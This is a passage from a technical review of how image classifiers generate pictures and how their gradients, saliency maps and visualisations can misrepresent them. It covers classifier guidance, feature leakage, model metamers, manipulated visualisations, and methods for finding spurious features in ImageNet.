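The title of Wang and Torr (2022), *Traditional Classification Neural Networks are Good Generators*, suggests that ordinary classifiers need little help. In their method, the image first passes through a masked autoencoder g, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of photographs, and only then reaches the classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes

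$$\nabla_x \log p(c \mid g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_g \log p(c \mid g)$$

where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of the autoencoder's output with respect to its input. The autoencoder thus filters every direction that the classifier proposes. It learned from the images themselves, without labels, so it provides the kind of information about p(x) that classification leaves out.

Wang and Torr start from a random input at 64 by 64 pixels and raise the resolution in stages to 256 by 256 over 2,000 to 3,000 steps. They use two classifiers together, an Inception network and a vision transformer. One additional loss makes images of the same class differ from each other. Another makes the mean and spread of the images' features match those of real photographs of the class, so the procedure also draws on the training data.

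Wang and Torr report an FID of 6.88 and an inception score of 326, close to the 332 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real photographs. But FID depends on the mean and covariance of an Inception network's features, and Wang and Torr's feature loss matches similar statistics, using an Inception network as one of its two classifiers. Their method therefore comes close to optimising the metric used to evaluate it. They also label their FID "a differentiable FID score" without explaining how it differs from the usual one. When they removed the autoencoder, the images were no longer meaningful to people. These results are evidence that a classifier can steer a separate model of images well, but not that the classifier itself contains such a model.

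### Generators and diffusion models as the prior

Other methods use a separate generator as the whole prior. Nguyen and colleagues describe one version in which the generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, and gradient ascent changes the code instead of the pixels. The images looked far more natural than those from hand-made priors but had little variety. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) improved the variety and quality by adding a prior on the code from a denoising autoencoder, and produced images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

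Classifier guidance uses a diffusion model as the prior. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on images with every level of noise that the diffusion model uses. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step the diffusion model proposes a bell curve for the next, slightly cleaner image, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Multiplying this bell curve by p(c | y) would restrict it to the chosen class. Over the narrow width of the curve, log p(c | y) is nearly a straight line, and multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line only moves its centre. The next image is therefore a draw from

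$$\mathcal{N}\left( \mu + s\, \Sigma\, \nabla_y \log p(c \mid y),\; \Sigma \right)$$

with s = 1. The classifier has to supply only the difference between the class score and the overall score, so the part that all its logits share doesn't matter here.

In practice s = 1 didn't work well for a diffusion model trained without labels. The following results are for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among generated ones:

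| Diffusion model | Guidance scale s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

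Guidance at s = 1 raised the FID of the model without labels from 26.21 to 33.03. With exact gradients, it should have brought that model close to the one with labels, which had an FID of 10.94. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but Dhariwal and Nichol could see that the images didn't match that class. This suggests that the classifier's gradient was a poor estimate of the difference between the two scores. Raising s to 10 helped but made the images less varied.

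A scale other than 1 also makes the scores at different noise levels inconsistent with each other. In the two-point example at y = 0 and σ = 0.5, the overall score is 0 and the classifier's gradient is 4, so their sum is 4, the correct class score. With s = 2 the sum is 8. Without noise, both scales select the same point, +1, so they should also give the same score as each other at every noise level. The best result in the table has a similar problem. A diffusion model trained with labels already contains the class information, so adding the classifier at s = 1 counts that information twice. The images become more typical of their classes, and recall falls from 0.63 to 0.52.

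Ho and Salimans also question these scores, because following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, and FID and the inception score both depend on a classifier.

### Guidance by a robust classifier

To make the gradients more reliable, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained the guiding classifier on adversarial images. They added noise to each training image, attacked the noisy image in up to seven steps, and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without this early stopping, the combination of heavy noise and a full attack could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training. The diffusion model, trained with labels, was the same as Dhariwal and Nichol's. At 128 by 128 pixels the results were:

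| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The improvement in FID over the ordinary classifier is small, so Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same class label and random numbers. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference.

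The best scale s was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Kawar and colleagues consider the robust classifier's value closer to the theory, but Bayes' rule gives s = 1 only for a diffusion model that doesn't receive the label. Their model does receive it, so the correct scale is zero. The result shows that a robust classifier gives more useful directions for sharpening the images, not that its gradient is closer to the true difference of scores.

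### Judging the classifier's share

A simple rule is to credit the classifier only with what changes when the classifier changes. Applying it means running the procedure again with the same starting image, random numbers and prior, but with another classifier or none. Kawar and colleagues use paired images to isolate the effect of the guiding classifier in this way. Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs with swapped colour channels. Images drawn for it through a generator also had swapped colours, so the colours came from the classifier, even though the generator produced every pixel.

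Removing the classifier altogether would leave very different amounts of each image:

| Procedure | Supplied from outside | What remains without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | Random pixels, sometimes a hand-made prior | Static, or a smooth version of it |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis | Components at many resolutions, shifts, noise | No objects |
| DSF | Random alterations, sometimes a smoothness penalty | No objects |
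| Robust classifier with a seed | A blend of training photographs | Blurred colours and layout of the class |
| Wang and Torr | An autoencoder and feature statistics of real photographs | Whatever the autoencoder makes of random input |
| Classifier guidance | A diffusion model | A complete, realistic image |

With guidance at s = 1, an ideal classifier for a thousand equally common classes supplies at most 10 of the roughly 19,000 bits that separate a 64 by 64 pixel photograph from static, and the diffusion model supplies the rest. For Direct Ascent Synthesis and the DSF, the fairer control is a network of the same design with random weights, because the architecture alone can produce structure.

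The contributions of the classifier and the other components can't always be separated. Wang and Torr's images, for example, fail if either the classifier or the autoencoder is removed. The comparison also doesn't show whether a feature that comes from the classifier affects how the classifier labels real photographs, especially since a network can be modified to produce deceptive pictures.

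## When gradients and generated images misrepresent the classifier

Nobody knows which pixels a network relies on when it classifies an ordinary photograph as "dog". A gradient map that highlights the dog's face is therefore a plausible explanation that nobody can check. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which they knew which pixels the network relies on.

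Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block is always the same square crossed by lines, so it contains no information about the class. Chance decides which block goes on top. (The later test with a letter "A" beside a digit has a similar design.)

Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks had large logit gradients in the null block as well as on the digit, while the adversarially trained networks had large ones only on the digit.

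Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage, meaning that the gradient at one image also highlights places where the digit sits in other images. To test this idea, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. Ordinary networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted the digit and not the null block. The leakage was not left over from the random starting weights, because the gradients grew at least tenfold during training and ended up uncorrelated with their starting values.

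### Why gradients leak

Leakage is easiest to see in a simplified dataset that Shah and colleagues used for a proof. Each input has ten positions, five of which can contain a signal. One of these five, chosen at random, contains +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other four contain 0. Adding up the five numbers classifies every input correctly. The gradient of this sum is 1 at all five positions, so when the five numbers are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), it highlights the four empty positions as strongly as the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer has this kind of gradient when its margin is as large as possible.

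This gradient is correct as a derivative, because putting a 1 in an empty position would add evidence for +1. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this seems natural in hindsight, but someone reading the map would conclude that the network had relied on the empty positions.

Adversarial training rules out the simple sum, because an attack that can change every number by 0.35 can lower the sum by 1.75, which is more than the signal of 1. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 withstands the attack, which only reduces the signal to 0.65. Its gradient is zero at the empty positions. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against attacks of this size, its gradient highlighted only the signal.

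Even an ideal classifier of noisy inputs would have gradients that leak into empty positions on this dataset. Its class-probability gradient is proportional to the difference between the outputs of two denoisers, one given the correct label and the other the wrong one. Take the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) with noise of σ = 0.5. Given the label +1, the denoiser returns 0.93 at the third position and almost 0 elsewhere. Given −1, it returns about −0.25 at each of the four empty positions, because the most likely explanation is that noise has hidden a −1 at one of them. The gradient at each empty position is therefore 28% of the gradient at the third position.

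On BlockMNIST itself, an ideal classifier should leak much less. The nearest image of the other class has the null block in the same place and differs only in the digit, so both denoisers restore the same null block. This fits the account of Srinivas and colleagues, in which an ideal classifier's gradient does not highlight the distractor. Their account does not fit the simplified dataset, where the wrong label would move the signal to another position.

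### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

Shah and colleagues also ran tests on ordinary datasets. They ranked the pixels of every image by the absolute value of the logit gradient and made two new datasets. One kept only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy of the bottom-k% network from that of the top-k% network. A random ranking would give a difference of zero on average.

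For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for learning the task than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores. At k = 20%, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training. But the failure is not universal, since an ordinary fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers also had positive scores.

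These results are weaker evidence than the BlockMNIST experiment. A retrained network may use different features from the original one, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the class. For example, if the gradient traces the outline of a shoe, deleting those pixels leaves a shoe-shaped hole.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured leakage on BlockMNIST with integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the input. They used the size of the result in the null block as the measure of leakage:

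| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 99.1% | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.32 | 99.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, multi-step attacks | 2.31 | 99.0% | 92.8% | 28.1% |
| Penalty on the logit gradient | 3.46 | 94.6% | 83.5% | 21.1% |
| Penalty on the log-sum-exp gradient | 2.26 | 93.1% | 85.4% | 29.4% |

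The penalty on the logit gradient made the network considerably more robust but barely reduced leakage, so robustness alone doesn't prevent leakage. The penalty in the last row, which Yang and colleagues proposed, reduced leakage the most. It pushes the gradient of the implied log p(x) towards zero, which favours a flat density over an accurate one, so less leakage doesn't show that a network has learned the distribution of its inputs. The measure is also flawed because it doesn't compare the null block with the digit. A network with smaller logits would score better even if the same share of its gradient leaked.

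### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require knowing what a correct saliency map looks like. A map that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In the first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

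The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps show crisp outlines of the object, but the outlines were nearly the same when the weights were random. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. Guided Backpropagation's maps therefore depended mostly on the photograph, even though they look cleaner than the noisy plain gradient, which did depend on the network.

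In an integrated gradients map, a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the classifier's layers. The map's absolute values also stayed correlated with the original ones, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stayed visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the weights are.

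In the main reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out that a map of pure random noise passes the randomisation test easily, because two independent noise maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy maps over smooth ones. They also blurred parts of each image and checked how well each map predicted the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient here, although it had done worse in the randomisation test.

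Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is also legitimate. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do. ResNets also have connections that bypass each group of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

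The result also depends on the task. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), where the images contained several objects but only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also repeated the test and confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradient are sensitive to the weights. Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary check and cites its shortcomings. The test can identify maps that don't depend on the network, but it can't rank the maps that pass.

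### Images that only the network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for inputs that a network treats as equal to a natural image. They call these model metamers, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people. The procedure was:

1. Show the network a photograph and record the activations at one stage.
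2. Start from white noise and use gradient descent on the pixels to bring the activations at that stage as close as possible to the recorded ones.
3. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of two random training images, and the network gives both pictures the same label.
4. Ask people to assign the result to one of 16 categories.

For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from early stages but did little better than guessing on those from the latest stages. Many of these looked like noise, but the networks recognised them as well as the original photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks that recognise spoken words. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier for people to recognise.

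Metamers of some kind must exist because an image classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which an ImageNet classifier turns into 1,000 logits. Every image therefore has at least 149,528 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves all the logits practically unchanged. The experiment also showed that inputs with matching activations can look like noise.

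This is strong evidence against reading the logits of these networks as log-densities. Under that reading, two images with the same logits have the same implied p(x), so a photograph and an array resembling static would be equally probable, when in fact the photograph is far more probable. The class probabilities can still be perfect on photographs, because the training data contain no such arrays and the loss doesn't constrain the network's outputs on them.

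Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not. This doesn't conflict with the aligned gradients that Kaur and colleagues obtained with noise, because their noise was far stronger. A random change with a Euclidean length of 3, for example, alters each of the image's 150,528 numbers by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the weaker noise that Kaur and colleagues used was more than 20 times as strong.

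How recognisable a network's metamers are depends less on how robust it is than on how it was trained. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The version that blurred its signals slightly before reducing their resolution had metamers that were considerably easier to recognise.

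Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers of a standard network. When they did recognise a network's metamers, people usually could too. The noise-like images therefore reflect quirks of individual networks more than anything in their shared training data. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks.

People might have quirks of their own, but Feather and colleagues could not test this because they had no access to the brain's internal responses. *MAME* addresses this problem by using people's perceptual feedback to explore metamers. Feather and colleagues argue that such quirks are at least avoidable, since changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks.

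### Visualisations unrelated to behaviour

A picture can also be recognisable and tell us nothing about how the network treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks with this property. They started from Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the images that occur during activation maximisation. Suppose that F is the unit for "feather" and D is any other unit, such as one that responds to donuts. The detector's output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 otherwise, and k is a large constant. The new output unit can then be written as

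$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation, the second term is zero and A equals D, so the generated image shows a donut. In photographs, the unit still responds to feathers and not to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every output unit, and could make the generated images show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector made a few mistakes.

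Geirhos and colleagues also built a version without a detector. Activation maximisation usually drives a unit far above the activations that photographs produce, so they added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive within the photographs' range and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

Ordinary networks are not built this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualisation with those produced by photographs. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. An image made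 to activate the cat unit thus did so without producing the usual activations for cats in most of the earlier layers.

They then asked what anyone could infer from perfect visualisations. Suppose we know the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest outputs, and the two output values. Can we predict the output for a new image? Two linear functions of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, show the difficulty:

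$$f(x) = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,x_2$$

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a new output from the two extremes is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest outputs. The visualisations don't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new output is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

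A known limit on how fast the function changes can help with that last question, if the limit is small enough. If the output runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most L per unit of distance, it exceeds 0.5 everywhere within 1/(2L) of the point where it reaches 1. This gives some reason to trust visualisations of robust classifiers more, but only as a guide to images close to them.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, not what usually happens. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and a user normally has the network itself and many images, not just two extremes. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them, and always together with other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit. They add that people can manipulate this other evidence too.

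### High density for unfamiliar images

Even a model trained to estimate a density can mislead someone who uses it to recognise familiar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes log p(x) exactly, on CIFAR-10. They then measured the average negative log-density of several kinds of images, in bits for each number in the image, so lower values mean more probable images:

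| Images | Bits per number |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Constant images | 0.589 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers, which it had never seen, a much higher density than CIFAR-10 test images. The average difference in log density, summed over an image's 3,072 pixel values, was about 3,300 bits. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow barely changed the result. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

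Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of pixel values. The two datasets have similar average images, but the house-number images vary less around the average, with variances 11% to 21% lower in the three colour channels. They therefore sit closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is higher. Making images greyer also raised their density, as this explanation predicts.

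The same thing happens with an exact density, such as that of the 64 by 64 grey images with independent pixels of mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Images with the same mean but a standard deviation of 10 have, on average, a log-density under this distribution about 1,536 higher than that of genuine samples.

Density also depends on how we encode pixel values. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we store the square of the brightness instead, the density at the first value becomes nine times that at the second, even though no picture has become more or less familiar.

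Nalisnick and colleagues cite two early remedies. One group combined several generative models and measured how much they disagreed, and another showed the model unusual images during training. The first changes the measure and the second changes the training, so neither restores the simple reading of p(x). The first JEM usually ranked CIFAR-10 pictures above pictures of house numbers. It therefore does better than Glow at this task, but that isn't evidence that its density is more accurate.

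### Checks for a careful user

These failures suggest different checks for maps, pictures and densities:

1. Compute the class-probability gradient as well as the logit gradient, and don't rely on features that appear only in the latter.
2. Replace a highlighted region with the same region from another photograph and measure how the class probabilities change. Do the same with a region that the map leaves dark. On BlockMNIST, swapping the null block for a blank one was enough to show that the network didn't need it.
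3. Train a similar network on data with a known signal, once in a fixed place and once in varying places. This tests the mapping method, not the original network.
4. Randomise the weights from the top down and compare the signed maps. Include a map of pure noise as a control, and record how much the logits changed.
5. Generate each picture from several starting points, compare its activations in every layer with those of photographs, and show it to independently trained networks.
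6. Test a density on constant images, greyer copies of the data and another dataset. Treat unusually high values as suspicious, as well as low ones.

The second check is the most direct because it changes the input and observes how the original network responds. It can still give misleading results if the patched image doesn't look like a photograph, since the network may respond to the patch's edges instead of the missing content.

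An auditor who doesn't trust the network's builder has a harder task. Starting activation maximisation from a photograph instead of noise may expose a circuit like the one with the donut, because its detector would at first classify the image as natural. The silent units would be harder to detect this way, because they respond to unusually strong activation wherever the optimisation starts.

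## Finding spurious features from gradients and generated images

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google used an image classifier to generate pictures of dumbbells, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They started from random noise and changed it step by step towards the chosen class, with a hand-made prior that kept neighbouring pixels similar. They suggested that the training photographs might not have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This was a guess, because they reported neither a count of those photographs nor a test on dumbbells lying on the floor.

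In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported similar pictures from the DSF, which derives its direction from a network's weights. Besides the clocks at ten past ten, an ImageNet classifier produced plates with wine glasses and other dishes. The time on a clock is an odd spurious feature because only clocks show it. It is unlikely to make a network mistake something else for a clock, but it could make the network miss a clock at half past six. Wine glasses also appear without plates, so they could make the network detect a plate where there is none. Lee and colleagues presented the pictures as evidence of biases in the network but did not test whether glasses affect its labels.

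### Three claims about a feature

The dumbbell pictures might mean that arms occur with dumbbells in the training photographs, that the network has encoded arms, or that it relies on arms when it labels a photograph "dumbbell". Counting photographs can establish whether arms and dumbbells occur together. To test whether the network encodes arms, researchers usually train a small linear classifier to detect them from the network's internal activations. Testing whether the network relies on arms requires changing the arms while keeping everything else the same, then observing the output.

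A network can encode a feature without using it to predict a given class. Suppose the last layer before the logits has one unit that detects gym weights and another that detects arms, and the dumbbell logit is 3 times the first plus 0 times the second. A linear classifier trained on this layer can detect arms perfectly, but adding an arm to a photograph doesn't change the dumbbell logit.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well models encode traces that people can barely see and how much they rely on them. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, then recompressed the training photographs, varying how often a photograph received its class's combination instead of a random one. When more photographs received their class's combination, a linear classifier could read the settings better from the features of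 a ResNet-50 trained on the photographs.

Researchers measured how much the network relied on JPEG settings by classifying test photographs according to the examples with the most similar network features. In one run, each test photograph had the same JPEG settings as examples of its own class, and in another it had the same settings as examples of the other classes. The difference in accuracy between the runs grew with the correlation between JPEG settings and class in the training data.

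The two measures agreed less well when Stojnić and colleagues used captioned photographs and varied the correlation between subjects and camera settings. Stronger correlations made the camera interfere more with recognising the subject, but the results for encoding were less clear. A linear classifier is therefore not a dependable substitute for testing reliance. Generated pictures would not have helped much here either, because people can't easily see the traces.

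### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used an adversarially trained network to suggest spurious features and then tested ordinary networks for reliance on them. Their procedure was:

1. Take a robust ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units in the layer before the logits.
2. For each class, multiply each unit's average activation by its weight in the class's logit. Keep the five units with the largest products.
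3. For each unit, collect the five images of the class that activate it most, heatmaps of where they do so, and copies of the images altered by gradient ascent to activate it more strongly.
4. Show these to five paid online workers, along with a definition and photographs of the class. Ask whether the unit responds to the main object, a separate object or the background, and take the majority answer.
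5. Find the 65 training images of the class that activate the unit most, and use their heatmaps to mark the feature.
6. Add noise to the marked regions and measure how much accuracy ordinary networks lose.

The altered images helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, in a photograph of a cougar behind wires, the heatmap covered both the animal and the wires. Gradient ascent made the wires more prominent, which showed that the unit responded to them rather than to the cougar.

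Singla and Feizi examined 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, choosing those on which several networks did especially well or badly. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units, five per class, to be spurious, and these came from 93 classes. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". In a second survey, workers compared the strongest and weakest activations among the 65 images for each spurious unit. For 152 of the 160 units, a majority agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both, so a judgement based on five images usually held for the other 60.

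For the noise test, let m be a mask between 0 and 1, z random noise with variance 1, and σ its strength. The altered image is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. At σ = 0.25, people can still easily recognise the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the clean images of drakes correctly. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature cost at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

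This is an intervention on the networks people use, not only on the robust one used to find the features. But it measures their response to noisy water rather than missing water. Singla and Feizi chose noise because blacked-out regions would look unlike anything in the training set, although strong noise is unusual in photographs too. Ordinary networks are sensitive to noise almost anywhere, so the difference between the losses for the water and the head is better evidence than either loss alone. The drake result also doesn't show that water alone would produce the label "drake".

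### Spurious Features Everywhere

About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Ranking units by their average contribution to the logit can miss such a feature. If one unit adds 1 to the logit in every photograph and another adds 4 in only 15% of them, their averages are 1 and 0.6. The second unit therefore ranks lower, although its contribution has a variance of 2.04 and the first unit's has a variance of zero.

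Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for directions in which a class's training photographs vary. Let φ(x) be the activations before the logits and w_k the weights of class k. The products of the two form a vector ψ_k(x), whose entries add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions v_l along which this vector varies most within the class. Each direction contributes

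$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big( \sum_j v_{l,j} \Big) \sum_j v_{l,j} \big( \psi_{k,j}(x) - \bar\psi_{k,j} \big)$$

to the logit, where ψ̄_k is the class average and j runs over the entries of each vector. The contributions of all the directions add up to the logit exactly, again apart from a constant, so removing one of them has a known effect.

To see what a direction represents, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient of α_l in a robust ResNet-50, up to a Euclidean distance of 30. Starting from grey matters because a photograph might already contain the feature. They did this for the 128 directions with the most variance in each class, then kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. The procedure doesn't directly maximise the probability of the class, so if the network confidently labels a picture of a feeder with no bird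 "hummingbird", the feeder may be enough on its own to produce that label.

A researcher then inspected each picture, the five training photographs with the largest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. They marked a direction as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly avoided the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 directions, and 322 remained after a second person checked them, in 233 classes.

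### Photographs with the feature but not the object

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a network predict the class when the object is absent. To find such cases, they sorted the 9 million photographs of the OpenImages collection by α_l and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept only photographs that did not show the object and that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. For the classes they illustrate, this left between 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", or 12% to 29% of those examined.

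Graffiti was enough for the classifier to predict "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves were enough for "koala". It also labeled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. An ordinary test set would rarely expose these errors because it contains few images of, for example, feeders without hummingbirds. By contrast, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so the classifier also mislabels some ordinary photographs of fountains as "fireboat".

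From these searches they built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They compared the probability a network gives the class on these photographs with the probability it gives on real examples of the class. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real example gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen test photograph, so a perfect score is 1.

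| Network | Training | AUC | AUC after repair | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4%, 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8%, 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1%, 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet first | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0%, 87.0% |
| EVA-G CLIP | Other large collections first | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8%, 89.8% |

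The robust network ranked a photograph without the object above a real example in 37% of comparisons, and EVA-G CLIP did so in 8%. Pretraining ConvNeXt-L on the larger version of ImageNet, which has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, improved it considerably but did not remove the problem.

Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of four networks misclassified it, so these percentages are not error rates for photographs of bird feeders in general. The test is harder than a random sample would be, and probably hardest for networks similar to those four.

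The repair, called SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of a class's spurious directions S_k from its logit:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

If the feeder direction contributes 4 of the 9 points in a hummingbird logit, the repaired logit is 5. For another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with α_l over the class's training photographs. This requires no new labels or retraining. The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy, partly because it had been relying on the shortcut to classify some test images correctly. For example, cropping had removed the puck from some pictures labelled "puck".

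SpuFix also provides better evidence of reliance than the retrieved photographs do. Those photographs are unaltered and may share foliage or a blurred background as well as a feeder. Subtracting a direction changes the network's own computation, and the higher AUC shows that these directions contributed to the errors. The robust network's score is still well below 1 after the repair, so the same mistakes must also have other causes.

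A later search of all ImageNet classes examined single units, as Singla and Feizi had, and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the higher count mainly to looser criteria, since that search looked for any spurious feature, not just harmful ones. The search still missed the bird feeder because the five highest-ranked units for "hummingbird" responded to similar things.

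### Changing a photograph just enough

A counterfactual image is a photograph altered just enough to change its predicted class. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, started from a photograph x₀ and maximised the log-probability of a target class k within a limited distance:

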